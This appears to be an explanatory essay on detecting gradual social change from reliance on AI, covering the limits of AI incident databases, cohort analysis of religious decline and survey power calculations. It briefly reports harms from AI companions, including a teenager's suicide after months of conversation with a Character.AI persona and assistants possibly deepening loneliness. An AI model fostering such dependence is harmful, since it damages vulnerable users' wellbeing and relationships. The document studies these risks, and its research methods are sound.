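# Measuring slow social change from everyday reliance on AI

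## What an eventless shift is and why incident reports miss it

An eventless shift is a gradual change in a population's habits, relationships or values without any single event that someone could report. Most societies have been through several. For example, people marry later than their grandparents did and write fewer letters, but neither change happened on a particular day. Sociologists find such changes by asking a population the same questions year after year and comparing the answers.

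Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT may be causing new eventless shifts. Reliance on AI means regularly using an AI system for something a person would otherwise do alone or with other people. It includes AI companionship, which is the use of an AI system for friendship, romance or emotional support, and delegated judgment, which is letting the system settle a question of fact, value or action that the person would otherwise have settled. Either habit could change how people treat one another or form their opinions. Such changes may well be slow, and the organizations that monitor AI could miss them because they mostly watch for incidents.

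Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the share of adults who told a friend about their last serious worry fell from 60% to 52% over ten years. This could happen without any friendship ending. Someone who used to call a friend after a bad day at work might now tell a chatbot instead on some evenings, and the friend, who was not expecting a call, would notice nothing. This decline in confiding is an eventless shift because of its outcome, whatever the cause. Longer working hours could produce the same eight-point drop.

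A population that asks AI before asking relatives is a different sort of case, because the shift involves AI by definition. For example, a woman might type her child's symptoms into an AI before she calls her mother. She may still call, but the order of asking has changed, and perhaps also the number of questions that reach her mother.

Another example is a population that accepts AI verdicts on moral questions. Someone asks whether it would be wrong to skip a cousin's wedding, reads the answer and goes along with it. Each acceptance may be sensible. The shift is that a growing share of people consider the question no further, and it would be just as real and as hard to notice if every verdict were good.

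### How incident databases work

The two best-known public collections are the AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit project, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,600 entries in the first and more than 17,000 in the second. Both follow a model from fields such as aviation and computer security. The purposes listed in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) include preventing a repeat of past harms, identifying new risks and checking whether safeguards work. An event helps with all of these because an investigator can ask what happened and what would have stopped it.

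The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether a submission describes a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether that system helped cause the event, whether somebody or something suffered harm or came credibly close to it, and whether the evidence is adequate. On the first question, it adds that "A general risk, trend, or criticism is not enough." Each record has fields for a date and the harmed party, and is based on at least one published source.

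The fall in confiding fails the first question because there is no specific event. It would also have trouble with the third, the editors' but-for test, which asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Nobody can answer that about a national average from a news report. The case of the family that consults a chatbot first meets the requirement for AI involvement but has no harmed party to enter, because the editors require a consequence beyond ordinary inconvenience. A person who accepted one of the moral verdicts is satisfied and has nothing to submit.

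A sociologist could submit a study of the whole population. Atherton and McGregor would have editors file it as an "issue", their category for hazards and concerns without a qualifying event. This category includes aggregate studies that report a pattern but identify no cases. The AI Incident Database applied a similar rule in an earlier explanation of its categories, where it turned down a news story about deepfakes and internet relationships with the words "We lack a specific example." In *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), slides for a government workshop, the database's team recalled rejecting "hazards" as a name for what it collects because the word was "Not event-y".

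The editors know about this gap. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses harms that are spread over thousands of people and may be unobservable in any one of them. It describes such cases as among the most pressing to identify and the hardest to analyse, and says that the database does index them. Its example is a record about YouTube, whose recommendations reportedly pushed election-fraud content to users who already doubted the result. That record at least had a named product and an identifiable election. The 2026 guide is stricter about patterns, though its exclusions are presumptions that an editor may override. It also warns researchers that a lack of records does not mean a lack of incidents.

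The OECD's definition is wider. Under its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an incident may be an "event, circumstance or series of events", and harm to communities counts, so a decline in confiding might qualify as a circumstance. But the monitor relies on clusters of news articles about the same event, and its software adds articles to a cluster for up to four days after the event. A drift over ten years has no single event from which to count those days. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that some stories about trends get through the filters anyway. In those cases, the database records a journalist's impression that something is changing, with no measure of how much.

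An incident report form can exclude an eventless shift even when it doesn't require a date. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a standard form of 29 fields for the OECD. Only seven are mandatory, and they include the type of harm, its severity and the AI system's part in it, but not the date or the affected party. Someone who wanted to report that people in her town confide less would therefore have to name a harm and connect it to an AI system before anyone had established the harm or the connection.

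Slow processes do enter the record when they end in something terrible. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) codes 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children and AI. One concerns a fourteen-year-old who talked for months with a persona on the companion service Character.AI and then died by suicide. Jiao and colleagues note that no single exchange in such a case has to cross a safety threshold. The case is in the collection because he died, and if the same months of conversation had only led him to see less of his friends, there would have been no report to code.

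Researchers can also look for harm without starting from an incident. Rowe and colleagues used a language model to filter 5.7 million Reddit posts and kept about 575,000 that described harms or worries connected with AI, including grief over companion systems that a company had discontinued. This method catches much that news reports miss, but it depends on people feeling that something is wrong and writing about it. People in the middle of an eventless shift may not feel that anything is wrong.

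### The accumulation argument

A gap in the records does not prove that anything is being missed, so the case for worrying has to come from elsewhere. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) makes the most explicit recent version of that case. Its "Trajectory Neglect Thesis" is that people concerned with AI safety underestimate harms that depend on a history of use, because they focus on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. The reasoning runs roughly as follows.

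1. A reply from an AI system can be acceptable when a reviewer looks at it alone. Li and colleagues imagine a user who keeps asking whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every answer acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible reading and breaks no rule.
2. Replies influence what comes after them. The user's reaction to one answer shapes the next question, and a system with memory can carry an assumption from one session into another. What the hundredth answer does to the user depends on the ninety-nine before it.
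3. Modest effects can become serious if they persist, reinforce one another or extend across a large population.
4. An inspection of single outputs, or a register of single incidents, cannot detect an effect that lies in the sequence.
5. So the absence of unacceptable outputs in a sample is no ground for calling a system safe for sustained use.

This is a modest conclusion about what people can infer from a certain kind of evidence, and Li and colleagues say explicitly that they do not assume repeated use is harmful. Few would dispute that a harmless-looking reply can belong to a harmful series, or that spot checks miss such a series. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticizes its own field, AI safety, for concentrating on risks visible at one point in time.

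The argument depends most on steps 2 and 3, and most of the evidence for them comes from research on social media. Li and colleagues cite research in which users became more likely to express moral outrage after their earlier expressions of it won approval. They also cite a study of adolescents in which more social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some, worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest. The second finding complicates any prediction that a population will shift, because effects in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. An argument about one user's trajectory therefore supports a claim about an eventless shift only if enough users are moving the same way.

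It is also hard to tell whether an assistant caused a change. Li and colleagues note that if someone grows lonelier while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed, the person may have turned to it out of loneliness, or both. Providers can search their logs, and researchers have looked for signs of disempowerment in conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, but logs don't record what users left undone elsewhere, such as calling a friend.

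A sceptic can make a stronger objection, that "accumulation" seems able to explain any result. *The silent accumulation* (Šucha, 2026) compares everyday AI to a pollutant such as lead, which regulators once thought safe at low levels, and distinguishes three ways in which exposure might add up. Effects may sum, amplify one another, or stay negligible until exposure reaches a critical level and then appear abruptly. A steady decline can then be read as a sum, a steep one as amplification, and no decline as a sign that the threshold still lies ahead. Researchers can also switch outcomes. If confiding has not declined, they can look at attention, then identity, and some indicator will have changed.

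The usual reply is that this is a fair demand for measurement. Li and colleagues explicitly accept that whoever alleges harm must specify an adverse outcome and examine how it relates to AI use. Šucha goes further and states what would count against each of his hypotheses. His hypothesis about social connection would lose support if people with a lot of AI-mediated interaction scored no lower on empathy than people with little, given the same total amount of social contact. He adds that the case for intensive regulation would weaken if the first years of monitoring showed no association.

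That answer has the right form but still lacks numbers. Šucha does not say how large a decline he expects, by when, or at what level of exposure someone who believes in a threshold should abandon the idea. Until someone specifies these, the threshold version is compatible with any result, and the sceptic is right about it. For the confiding example, a proper claim would set out, before anyone looks at the data, the question, the population, the starting figure, the smallest fall that matters and the year by which it should be visible.

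### Change and harm

If measurements show that people turn to their relatives for advice less often, that could be a loss. A daughter who called her mother about her child's fever, for example, may also have let her mother hear how exhausted she was. It could be a gain for a young man whose family would have shamed him for asking or told him something false. It could also be neither, if the family talks as often as before but about other things. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from a survey question about whom people ask first.

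*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) offers a usable definition of harm. An AI companion harms people if its user, or others, end up worse off overall than they would have been either without the companion or with a more responsibly designed one. The paper does not try to weigh a harm to one person against a benefit to another, so by its definition the same change may leave the mother worse off and the daughter better off.

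Under this definition, measuring a shift doesn't establish whether it is harmful. A trend shows how the present differs from the past, but judging harm requires comparing the present with what would have happened without AI. Confiding might fall even though AI slowed the fall, say by helping shy people rehearse a difficult conversation. It might also hold steady when it would have recovered without AI, in which case there is harm even though the trend is flat. For moral verdicts, judging harm also involves a dispute that no survey can settle, over whether it is bad to hand a moral question to AI if the answer is right.

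### The basic survey terms

A *baseline* is the starting level against which researchers measure a change. Getting one is already difficult for AI because ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so a researcher who did not ask people about confiding until 2025 has a starting figure already affected by chatbot use. This makes questions from earlier rounds of long-running surveys valuable, even if they were not written with AI in mind. Šucha proposes adding new indicators to existing programmes such as the European Social Survey, which would at least start a baseline now.

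In a *repeated cross-section*, researchers ask a new sample of the population the same questions in each round. This suits an eventless shift because it tracks the whole population, including young people as they come of age, but it can't show how individuals change. A drop in confiding from 60 to 52 people in 100 could mean that eight people stopped and nobody started, or that twenty stopped and twelve started, which would be a very different social change.

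A *panel study* questions the same people several times, so it can tell the two apart. It can also show whether heavy chatbot use came before or after the drop in confiding, which helps with attribution but doesn't solve it. However, some people drop out, and if the loneliest drop out first, the remaining panel will look more sociable than the country is.

*Sampling error* is the difference between a sample and the whole population that arises by chance from who was questioned. With 1,000 randomly chosen adults, a true figure of 60 per cent will usually come out somewhere between 57 and 63, so a fall of two points from one survey round to the next may be due to chance alone. The term does not cover other errors, such as those caused by a question that half the respondents misread, and a larger sample does not fix them.

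### A precedent

Sociologists of religion have already had a dispute of this kind, because religion declines without incidents. People who drift away from church don't announce it and often could not say which Sunday was their last. For decades competent scholars denied that any general decline was under way, above all in the United States, and as late as 1999 the American sociologist Rodney Stark declared the theory of secularisation dead. Their doubts were reasonable, since the totals moved little from one year to the next and religious revivals were plain to see. The argument changed once researchers had many years of answers to nearly identical questions and could sort them by year of birth. These showed that each generation was a little less religious than the one before. Researchers could establish this without first agreeing on whether less religion is a good thing. But they had decades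 of data, while researchers studying AI have only a few years, during which the technology has kept changing.

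## How generational analysis revealed religious decline

In 1989 the sociologist and Catholic priest Andrew Greeley reviewed American survey data on religion in *Religious Change in America*. He found that a few minor items had changed, but most of the others fitted what he called "the stability model". Critics of the secularisation thesis, the idea that modernisation weakens religious belief and practice, used the United States as their main counterexample because it was a rich, modern country whose people kept going to church. Later writers who noticed some decline tended to play it down. Robert Putnam and David Campbell estimated in 2010 that Americans would take a couple of centuries to fall to European levels of observance.

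The sociologists of religion Voas and Chaves (2015) argued in *Is the United States a Counterexample to the Secularization Thesis?* that religious decline in the United States was already decades old and worked the same way as in Europe. Their questionnaire was no better than Greeley's, but they had another twenty-five years of answers, and they sorted the answers by respondents' year of birth.

Greeley was right that the totals had been stable. In the figures that Voas and Chaves give for US-born adults, 51.9% attended services at least once a month in 1973 and 51.6% in 1988. The share who called their religious affiliation strong rose slightly, from 49.2% in 1974 to 51.1% in 1988. By 2014, attendance had fallen to 42.9% and strong affiliation to 43.9%, and the process behind the drop had been under way throughout the years when the totals were stable.

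### Four decades of the same questions

The American data come from the General Social Survey, which has covered roughly 1,500 to 3,000 adults in each round since 1972. For Britain, Voas and Chaves used the British Social Attitudes surveys of 1983 to 2013, which covered more than 3,000 adults a year. For Canada, they used a national survey of 10,000 to 25,000 people a round from 1985 to 2012. For Australia (1971–2011) and New Zealand (1986–2013), they used census tables, which covered far more people but measured religion only by affiliation.

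The surveys are repeated cross-sections, so researchers can't follow one person through them, but they can follow a birth cohort, the people born in the same span of years. For example, Americans born in the 1940s were about 30 in the 1974 round and about 60 in the 2004 round.

Following a cohort over time works only if its members stay roughly the same, and immigration adds new ones. Voas and Chaves therefore included only native-born people. The British survey did not ask about country of birth until recently, so for Britain they used white respondents as a rather crude substitute. They also left out people under 20, whose religious habits are often still changing, and people over 84. When they put immigrants back into the American data, the trends hardly changed.

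The American trends are all slow. The share of Americans who said they had no religion rose from 3% in 1957 to 20% in 2012, and the share who never attend services doubled from 13% in 1990 to 26% in 2014. Belief in God fell from 99% in the 1950s to 92% in 2008, and literal belief in the Bible fell from about 40% to just over 30% in three decades. Meanwhile, the share of people who are at least moderately spiritual but no more than slightly religious grew from 9% in 1998 to 17% in 2014, and more people now believe in life after death. Voas and Chaves do not count either change as a revival, because the growth came mostly from people with little or no religion.

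Voas and Chaves also think that some of the rise in "none" and "never" reflects candour, because people with very little religion used to claim one and now don't. They treat that as an important cultural change in itself, which seems right, but it means that the figures don't measure how many people lost a faith they once held. Sociologists still dispute whether the most intense kind of religion has declined at all.

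### How a population can change when nobody in it does

The idea behind sorting by birth year goes back to the demographer Norman Ryder. Ryder (1985), in *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change*, first published in 1965, used "demographic metabolism" to describe how a society continues as its members die and new ones arrive. The new members have had different schooling and friends and lived through different historical events, so they may think differently. Fosse and Winship (2023), in *The Anatomy of Cohort Analysis*, say Ryder's main insight was that a population can change even if no individual in it changes over the life course.

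In a town where half of the people who die each year were churchgoers, but only a quarter of those who turn 18 go to church, the share of churchgoers will fall every year even if nobody stops going. Sociologists call this cohort replacement. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart applied the same reasoning to shifts in values.

Voas and Chaves drew a separate line for each cohort across the survey years. In Britain the lines for religious affiliation are nearly flat, and each lies below the previous cohort's. About 30% of Britons born before the First World War attended services at least monthly, against about 7% in the youngest adult cohort. Belief in God, with or without doubts, fell from 58.5% among those born between 1905 and 1924 to 17.2% among those born in the late 1980s. Individuals did convert and lapse, Voas and Chaves note in a shorter summary, but the gains and losses roughly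 balanced within each generation.

The American lines are in the same order, but between about 1978 and 1988 strong affiliation rose by around ten points in every cohort, and churchgoing rose too. Putnam and Campbell read this as a reaction to the upheavals of the 1960s and early 1970s. During the same years, more religious cohorts were dying and less religious ones were reaching adulthood, so the total changed little. Greeley published his book just as the revival was ending. After that, little changed within cohorts, and the total began to fall.

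### Why age, year and birth year cannot be separated

Flat lines, one below another, do not quite prove that generations are the cause, because three kinds of influence could be at work. An age effect comes from growing older, as when people return to church once they have children. A period effect comes from events that affect everyone at once. A cohort effect comes from the years in which a person was born and raised. These effects are hard to separate because any two of a person's age, their birth year and the calendar year determine the third.

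Suppose that religiosity follows a simple equation, with one slope for each influence:

religiosity = constant + *a* × age + *p* × year + *c* × birth year

Now pick any number *d*. Add *d* to the age slope, subtract *d* from the period slope and add *d* to the cohort slope. The predicted value changes by

*d* × age − *d* × year + *d* × birth year = *d* × (age − year + birth year)

Age equals year minus birth year, so the bracket is always zero and the predictions stay the same however large *d* is.

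A small invented example makes it easier to see what this allows. In 2000, 40% of a town's 30-year-olds and 50% of its 50-year-olds go to church. In 2020, the figures are 30% and 40%. People born in 1970 appear twice, aged 30 and then aged 50, and both times 40% of them go. The following explanations all fit these four figures exactly, in percentage points per year:

| Explanation | Age slope | Period slope | Cohort slope |
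|---|---|---|---|
| Only generations differ (*d* = 0) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Ageing and the times pull in opposite directions (*d* = 0.5) | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Ageing and the times pull harder, and generations grow more religious (*d* = 1) | +1 | −1 | +0.5 |

For example, the 30-year-olds of 2020 are ten points less religious than the 30-year-olds of 2000. The two groups are the same age, but the second was born and observed 20 years later. In the top row, the whole difference is due to birth year. In the middle row, it is all due to changes that affected everyone between 2000 and 2020. In the bottom row, those changes lower religiosity by 20 points and the later birth year raises it by ten. The same figures are therefore consistent with each generation being either less or more religious than the last.

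More data of the same kind won't help, since the three explanations also lead to the same predictions for 2040. *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects* points out that the problem would remain even if researchers observed the whole population. Panel studies have the same problem, because the people they follow still age exactly one year with each calendar year.

For a long time this allowed sociologists to disagree. In 1987 one pair of researchers reported a generational decline in American churchgoing, and three months later another pair, including Greeley, reported that churchgoing was largely stable. In 2010 the sociologist Philip Schwadel reported that churchgoing depended strongly on age and hardly at all on cohort. A year later, using a different method, he attributed a moderate decline mainly to differences between cohorts.

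Several statistical techniques do produce a single answer, but only by adding an assumption that the user may not notice. Winship, Powers and their co-authors (2014) reanalysed published studies that had used one popular technique, the intrinsic estimator, and found that coding the age, period and cohort groups differently could sometimes lead to the opposite conclusion. The sociologist Norval Glenn said that researchers looking for a technique that would always work mechanically were repeatedly attempting something "logically impossible".

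### Firebaugh's decomposition

Voas and Chaves mostly avoided this problem by asking the easier question of how much of the change took place within cohorts and how much came from one cohort replacing another. In the late 1980s, the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh had developed a method for this that needs only ordinary regression.

1. Regress the outcome on survey year and birth year. The survey-year slope measures how fast the outcome moves within a cohort as time passes. The birth-year slope measures how much people born a year apart differ in the same survey.
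2. Multiply the survey-year slope by the number of years between the first and last survey. This gives the change within cohorts.
3. Multiply the birth-year slope by the increase in the average birth year of the people surveyed. This gives the change from cohort replacement.
4. Add the two and compare the sum with the change that actually occurred. A large discrepancy would mean that straight lines describe the data badly.

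For religious affiliation in Britain, the slope is +0.039 points a year for survey year and −0.828 points a year for birth year. Over 30 years, the survey-year slope gives a gain of 1.2 points. The average birth year rose by only 25.8 years over that period, because adults in the later surveys were about four years older on average. Multiplying 25.8 by the birth-year slope gives a loss of 21.3 points. The two effects add up to a fall of about 20.1 points, and the observed fall was 20.2. The fit is a little looser for attendance, where cohort replacement implies a fall of 8.2 points and the observed fall was 7.0.

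These are the main results, in percentage points:

| Country and measure | Years | Observed change | From cohort replacement | From change within cohorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, has a religion | 1983–2013 | −20.2 | −21.3 | +1.2 |
| Britain, attends monthly | 1983–2013 | −7.0 | −8.2 | +0.5 |
| Australia, has a religion | 1971–2011 | −17.3 | −11.8 | −4.2 |
| New Zealand, has a religion | 1986–2013 | −27.8 | −14.9 | −13.4 |
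| Canada, has a religion | 1985–2012 | −13.8 | −8.5 | −6.3 |
| US, strong affiliation | 1974–2014 | −5.6 | −18.1 | +12.3 |
| US, attends monthly | 1973–2014 | −9.3 | −14.7 | +4.9 |
| US, attends monthly | 1988–2014 | −9.2 | −9.1 | +0.2 |
| US, no doubt that God exists | 1988–2014 | −7.6 | −7.9 | −0.2 |

(For the surveys, the observed changes differ slightly from a plain subtraction of the first figure from the last. Voas and Chaves averaged the first two and the last two surveys to reduce noise, then scaled the result up to the full period.)

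The row for strong affiliation in the United States is the most useful one for studying a shift with no single event behind it. Strong affiliation fell by only 5.6 points in 40 years, but cohort replacement alone would have lowered it by 18.1 points. A rise within cohorts, much of it in the 1980s, offset about two-thirds of that decline.

The table also shows that differences between generations do not always account for all of the decline. In New Zealand, nearly half of it took place within cohorts, as adults gave up a religion they had previously claimed. Many Canadians did the same, though those born between 1925 and 1934 tended to drift away from services while keeping their religious identity. Some movement within cohorts may come from changes to the questionnaire. When the Australian census replaced a blank space with tick-boxes for the main denominations in 1991, the number of native-born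 Presbyterians aged 20 and over rose by a third.

Firebaugh himself had applied the method to American churchgoing in 1991, with Brian Harley, and found no generational decline. They had data from 1972 to 1989 and attributed the differences between cohorts to age. Voas and Chaves say this was a plausible reading at the time but that another quarter-century of data had made it untenable. So competent researchers using the same survey and method reached the wrong conclusion with 17 years of data, and research on chatbots covers far fewer years.

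### Could ageing and the times be cancelling out?

Firebaugh's method doesn't remove the ambiguity about age, period and cohort. Substituting year minus birth year for age in the earlier equation turns the survey-year slope into *a* + *p* and the birth-year slope into *c* − *a*. *Dissecting the Lexis Table* (Fosse, 2023) sets out the full algebra (a Lexis table is a grid of ages against years). The British survey-year slope is close to zero, so *a* and *p* add up to almost zero. Both may be tiny, or both may be large with opposite signs.

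The British slopes imply that, if there were no generational decline at all, ageing would have to add 0.83 points a year to religious affiliation while an increasingly secular climate took away 0.79. Over 30 years, a cohort would gain about 25 points from ageing and lose about 24 to the secular climate, so its affiliation would barely change.

Voas and Chaves do not find this credible, for several reasons. The balance would have to hold for three decades in Britain and, more or less, in every other country where researchers have found the same pattern. If people grew so much more religious with age, that ought to be visible somewhere.

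Upbringing also explains the differences between cohorts. Among Americans born before 1925, 98% say they grew up in a religion, compared with 87% of those born since 1985. Of those born before 1935, 72% remember attending services nearly every week at the age of 11 or 12, compared with 58% of those born since 1965. Less religious parents raise less religious children, who later become parents themselves. The rival explanation instead requires ageing to draw every adult steadily towards religion throughout life while another influence draws them away at the same rate.

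Two more of their reasons concern the shape of the lines. Constant age and period effects would space the British cohorts evenly, but the gaps are uneven, and the largest drops came among people born after the Second World War. The rival explanation would need extra cohort effects, some upward and some downward, to reproduce this pattern. And if ageing affects religion, it presumably does so through marriage, children or retirement, which would put bumps in the lines at particular ages, but the lines for affiliation have none.

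The arguments from shape are stronger than the others. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects*, show that only the straight-line part of each effect is undetermined. Researchers can estimate the bends, because they are the same for every value of *d*. Uneven gaps between cohorts are therefore evidence of a generational effect, but they don't determine the overall slope. For that, Voas and Chaves rely on judgements of plausibility and partly on what adults remember of their childhoods. Their judgements seem sound to me, as far as arithmetic can support them, because only the rival account needs a coincidence in each country.

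They claim only that each generation is less religious than the one before, and do not identify which social changes caused the decline.

### Stating the assumptions as numbers

Fosse and Winship propose turning such judgements into explicit ranges. Researchers cannot estimate *a*, *p* and *c* separately from the data, but they can estimate the sums *a* + *p* and *p* + *c*, so assuming a range for one slope gives ranges for the other two. In Fosse and Winship's example, the sums are 3 and −2. If a researcher assumes on theoretical grounds that the age slope lies between 0 and 2, the period slope must lie between 1 and 3 and the cohort slope between −5 and −3. The cohort slope is then negative, though its exact size is still unknown.

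If people in Britain become no less religious as they age, and gain at most 0.3 points a year, which would already add 18 points between the ages of 20 and 80, then the British slopes imply a cohort slope between −0.83 and −0.53 points per birth year. The generational decline disappears only if ageing adds at least 0.83 points a year, or about 50 points over the same 60 years. The case for a generational decline therefore depends on how plausible such a large ageing effect is.

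The bends can narrow a range further. Suppose the age curve, measured against its unknown straight line, dips by two units between 35 and 40. Suppose also that, on theoretical grounds, the outcome never falls with age. The straight line must then rise by at least two units between those ages to offset the dip. Fosse and Winship applied this reasoning to prostate cancer, assuming that a man's risk never falls between 40 and 85. That assumption was enough to show that diagnoses had risen from one cohort to the next.

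Fosse and Winship's analysis of homicide arrests among American men shows how much can depend on one assumption. They first assumed only that arrest rates rise with age until the early twenties and fall afterwards. This put the cohort slope between −1.45 and +1.43 on their scale, so later cohorts could have had either lower or higher arrest rates. They then also assumed that arrest rates did not fall steadily from the early 1980s to the early 1990s, when crack cocaine was spreading. This narrowed the range to between −1.46 and −0.72, which means that later cohorts had lower rates. Without the assumption about crack, the direction is unknown. Fosse and Winship acknowledge that the data cannot confirm or refute such assumptions, but critics can at least see them. Gowen, Fosse and Winship (2023), in *Cross-Group Differences in Age, Period, and Cohort Effects*, extended the method to differences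 between groups, with the gender wage gap as their example.

Ryder called separating age, period and cohort effects "a question without an answer", as Fosse and Winship report, and preferred to compare how successive cohorts developed as they aged. His approach works well for describing change but is less helpful for judging whether a change will last.

### What an age gap in chatbot use can show

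Suppose a 2026 survey finds that 40% of 20-year-olds, but only 10% of 60-year-olds, take a personal problem to an AI system before they take it to anyone they know. (The figures are invented.) Within a single survey year, age determines birth year, so the gap between young and old measures only the cohort slope minus the age slope and can't by itself show that a generation is turning away from human advice.

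In any one year of the General Social Survey, older Americans tend to be more trusting than younger ones because they belong to more trusting cohorts. Fosse followed the cohorts from 1972 to 2018 and found that trust had fallen steeply from one cohort to the next, especially among people born after the Second World War. Trust also fell somewhat as each cohort got older, so someone looking at a single year could wrongly conclude that people become more trusting with age.

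The difficulty is greater with chatbots because they reached all ages at once. The 20-year-old and the 60-year-old both first had the chance to use ChatGPT in late 2022. The 30-point gap between them could have at least three causes, and each would lead to a different outcome for the country in 2046.

- **Stage of life.** Young adults have more new problems, and fewer of them have a spouse to ask. In that case today's 20-year-olds will lose the habit by 40, the next 20-year-olds will have it, and the national average will stay about where it is.
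- **Slow adoption.** Older people are only later to take up a new tool. The gap will then close from below, and by 2046 perhaps 40% of every age group will ask an AI first.
- **Upbringing.** People who meet chatbots early keep the habit for life, and those who meet them late never quite acquire it. The average will then rise for decades as cohorts replace one another, as it fell for religion.

Only the last of these is a cohort effect, and the 20-year-olds of 2026 are poor evidence for it because they were already about 16 when ChatGPT appeared. To see how growing up with chatbots affects people, researchers need to study those who were young children in 2023–2026. Children who were 5 to 12 at some point in those years were born from 2011 to 2021 and will turn 20 between 2031 and 2041.

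Some of the data must still be collected now. Researchers need to start asking adults of all ages the same survey questions in 2026 at the latest, and preferably also use survey rounds from before late 2022. Today's 20-year-olds spent most of their childhood without chatbots, so their answers will be the baseline for 20-year-olds in 2036. Answers from older adults over the same decade will help show how much people of all ages have changed.

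Researchers also need to record how children use chatbots while they are still children. Voas and Chaves had to rely on adults' memories of how often they went to church at 11 or 12. Adults in 2040 may remember even less reliably how often they asked a chatbot about a quarrel at school.

From 2031, surveys will need to include enough members of the new cohorts for researchers to draw conclusions about them. Voas and Chaves plotted an American cohort in a given year only if at least 100 of its members had answered, and they usually grouped ten birth years together. Ten years is a very wide band for children whose experience of AI may differ from one school year to the next. Researchers will then have to question the same cohorts again around the age of 30, in the 2040s, when many will have partners and children. If these cohorts have lost the habit by then while older people have kept it,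 the habit was probably due to their age.

Even this would not separate the age, period and cohort slopes. Comparing 20-year-olds in 2026 with 20-year-olds in 2036 holds age constant but mixes the cohort slope with the period slope. To claim a generational rise, a researcher will have to set an upper limit on how quickly people could lose the habit through ageing alone, then check whether any rise is left. A clear cohort effect would still not identify AI as the cause, because the same children also lived through the pandemic school closures and grew up with smartphones. Separating these influences would require comparing children who used chatbots a great deal with otherwise similar children in the same cohort who did not.

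Cohort replacement is also too slow to have had much effect yet. Over three years, newcomers make up only about one adult in twenty. Even if they differed by 40 points from the people they replaced, the national average would move by about two points. If the share of people who confide in a friend, for example, changed by more than that between 2023 and 2026, the change would have to come mostly from adults changing their habits. Researchers can look for that without waiting for a new generation to reach adulthood.

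## How small a change repeated surveys can detect

The smallest change that repeated surveys can detect depends on how many people they question. A typical national survey can reliably detect a change between two rounds only if the true figure has moved by about four percentage points, and many attitudes take a decade to move that far.

### Comparing two rounds

The *power* of a survey design is the probability that researchers using it will detect a change of a given size if the change is real. Gerrodette (1987), in *A Power Analysis for Detecting Trends*, explains power through two mistakes researchers can make, which are reporting a trend that doesn't exist and missing one that does. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of the first mistake. Gerrodette, writing for ecologists, complains that there is no such convention for the second. Many social scientists aim for 80% power, which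 leaves a 20% chance of missing a real change of that size.

The calculation also needs a *design effect*, the factor by which a survey's sampling variance exceeds that of a simple random sample of the same size. It is usually above one because interviewers visit clusters of homes and neighbours tend to resemble each other, so the fifth interview on a street adds less information than the first. NORC, which runs the General Social Survey, estimates in *Sampling Design & Weighting* that 1,500 respondents in the early rounds were worth about 1,000 from a simple random sample. Smith, Shin and Tong (1996), in *A Report on Sample Frame Comparisons and Design Effects*, found an average design effect of 1.54 across 551 variables in the 1993 round. The figure was above 3 for race and region, which cluster heavily, and below 1 for sex, because men and women tend to live together.

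Suppose that 50% of people give a certain answer, each round has 3,000 respondents and the design effect is 1.5.

1. Divide 3,000 by 1.5. The sample is worth 2,000 people from a simple random sample.
2. The standard error of one round, which measures the typical size of its sampling error, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,000) = 0.0112, or 1.12 points.
3. Both rounds have sampling error, so the standard error of the difference between them is √2 times as large, or 1.58 points.
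4. To keep false alarms at 5%, researchers ignore any difference smaller than 1.96 standard errors, or 3.1 points.
5. If the true change were exactly 3.1 points, about half of all pairs of surveys would fall short of that limit by chance. For 80% of them to pass it, the true change must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. That makes (1.96 + 0.84) × 1.58 = 4.4 points.

The eight-point fall in confiding from the earlier example would be easy to detect this way. Detecting a two-point fall would require about 14,700 respondents in each round, because halving the detectable change takes four times as many people. If researchers ask only half of their 3,000 respondents the question, the smallest change they can detect rises to 6.3 points.

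In *3 Things You're Getting Wrong About Religion Data*, the political scientist Ryan Burge advises anyone analysing a long-running survey question to check their code if the answers shift by more than three or four points in under two years. If he is right about how slowly such answers move, two consecutive rounds of 3,000 respondents will seldom be enough to detect a real change, and an apparent jump may well be a mistake.

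Researchers who test many questions will also find some apparent changes that are due to chance. In 1993 NORC drew half of its sample from an old list of areas and half from a new one, so Smith and colleagues could check whether the two halves gave different answers. The halves differed on 32 of the 551 variables by the usual 5% standard, but chance alone would be expected to produce about 28 differences. Within groups of related questions, only one of ten vocabulary words and one of seven abortion questions differed, which suggested that most of the differences were accidental. Someone who searches 40 questions on friendship and trust for a change since 2022 should expect about two false alarms, and should check whether related questions changed too.

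### Fitting a trend to many rounds

A steady change is easier to detect with more rounds, since researchers can fit a line through all of them. The standard error of the line's slope is the standard error of one round divided by the square root of the sum of the squared distances, in years, between each round and the middle one. For eleven annual rounds, the distances run from −5 to +5 and their squares add up to 110. The slope's standard error is therefore 1.12 / √110 = 0.107 points a year, and multiplying by 2.8 (the 1.96 + 0.84 from before) gives a detectable trend of 0.30 points a year.

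The same formula gives these results for other schedules, always with 3,000 respondents a round:

| Schedule | Years covered | Smallest detectable trend (points a year) | Total change over the period (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 annual rounds | 2 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 5 annual rounds | 4 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 6 rounds, one every two years | 10 | 0.37 | 3.7 |
| 11 annual rounds | 10 | 0.30 | 3.0 |
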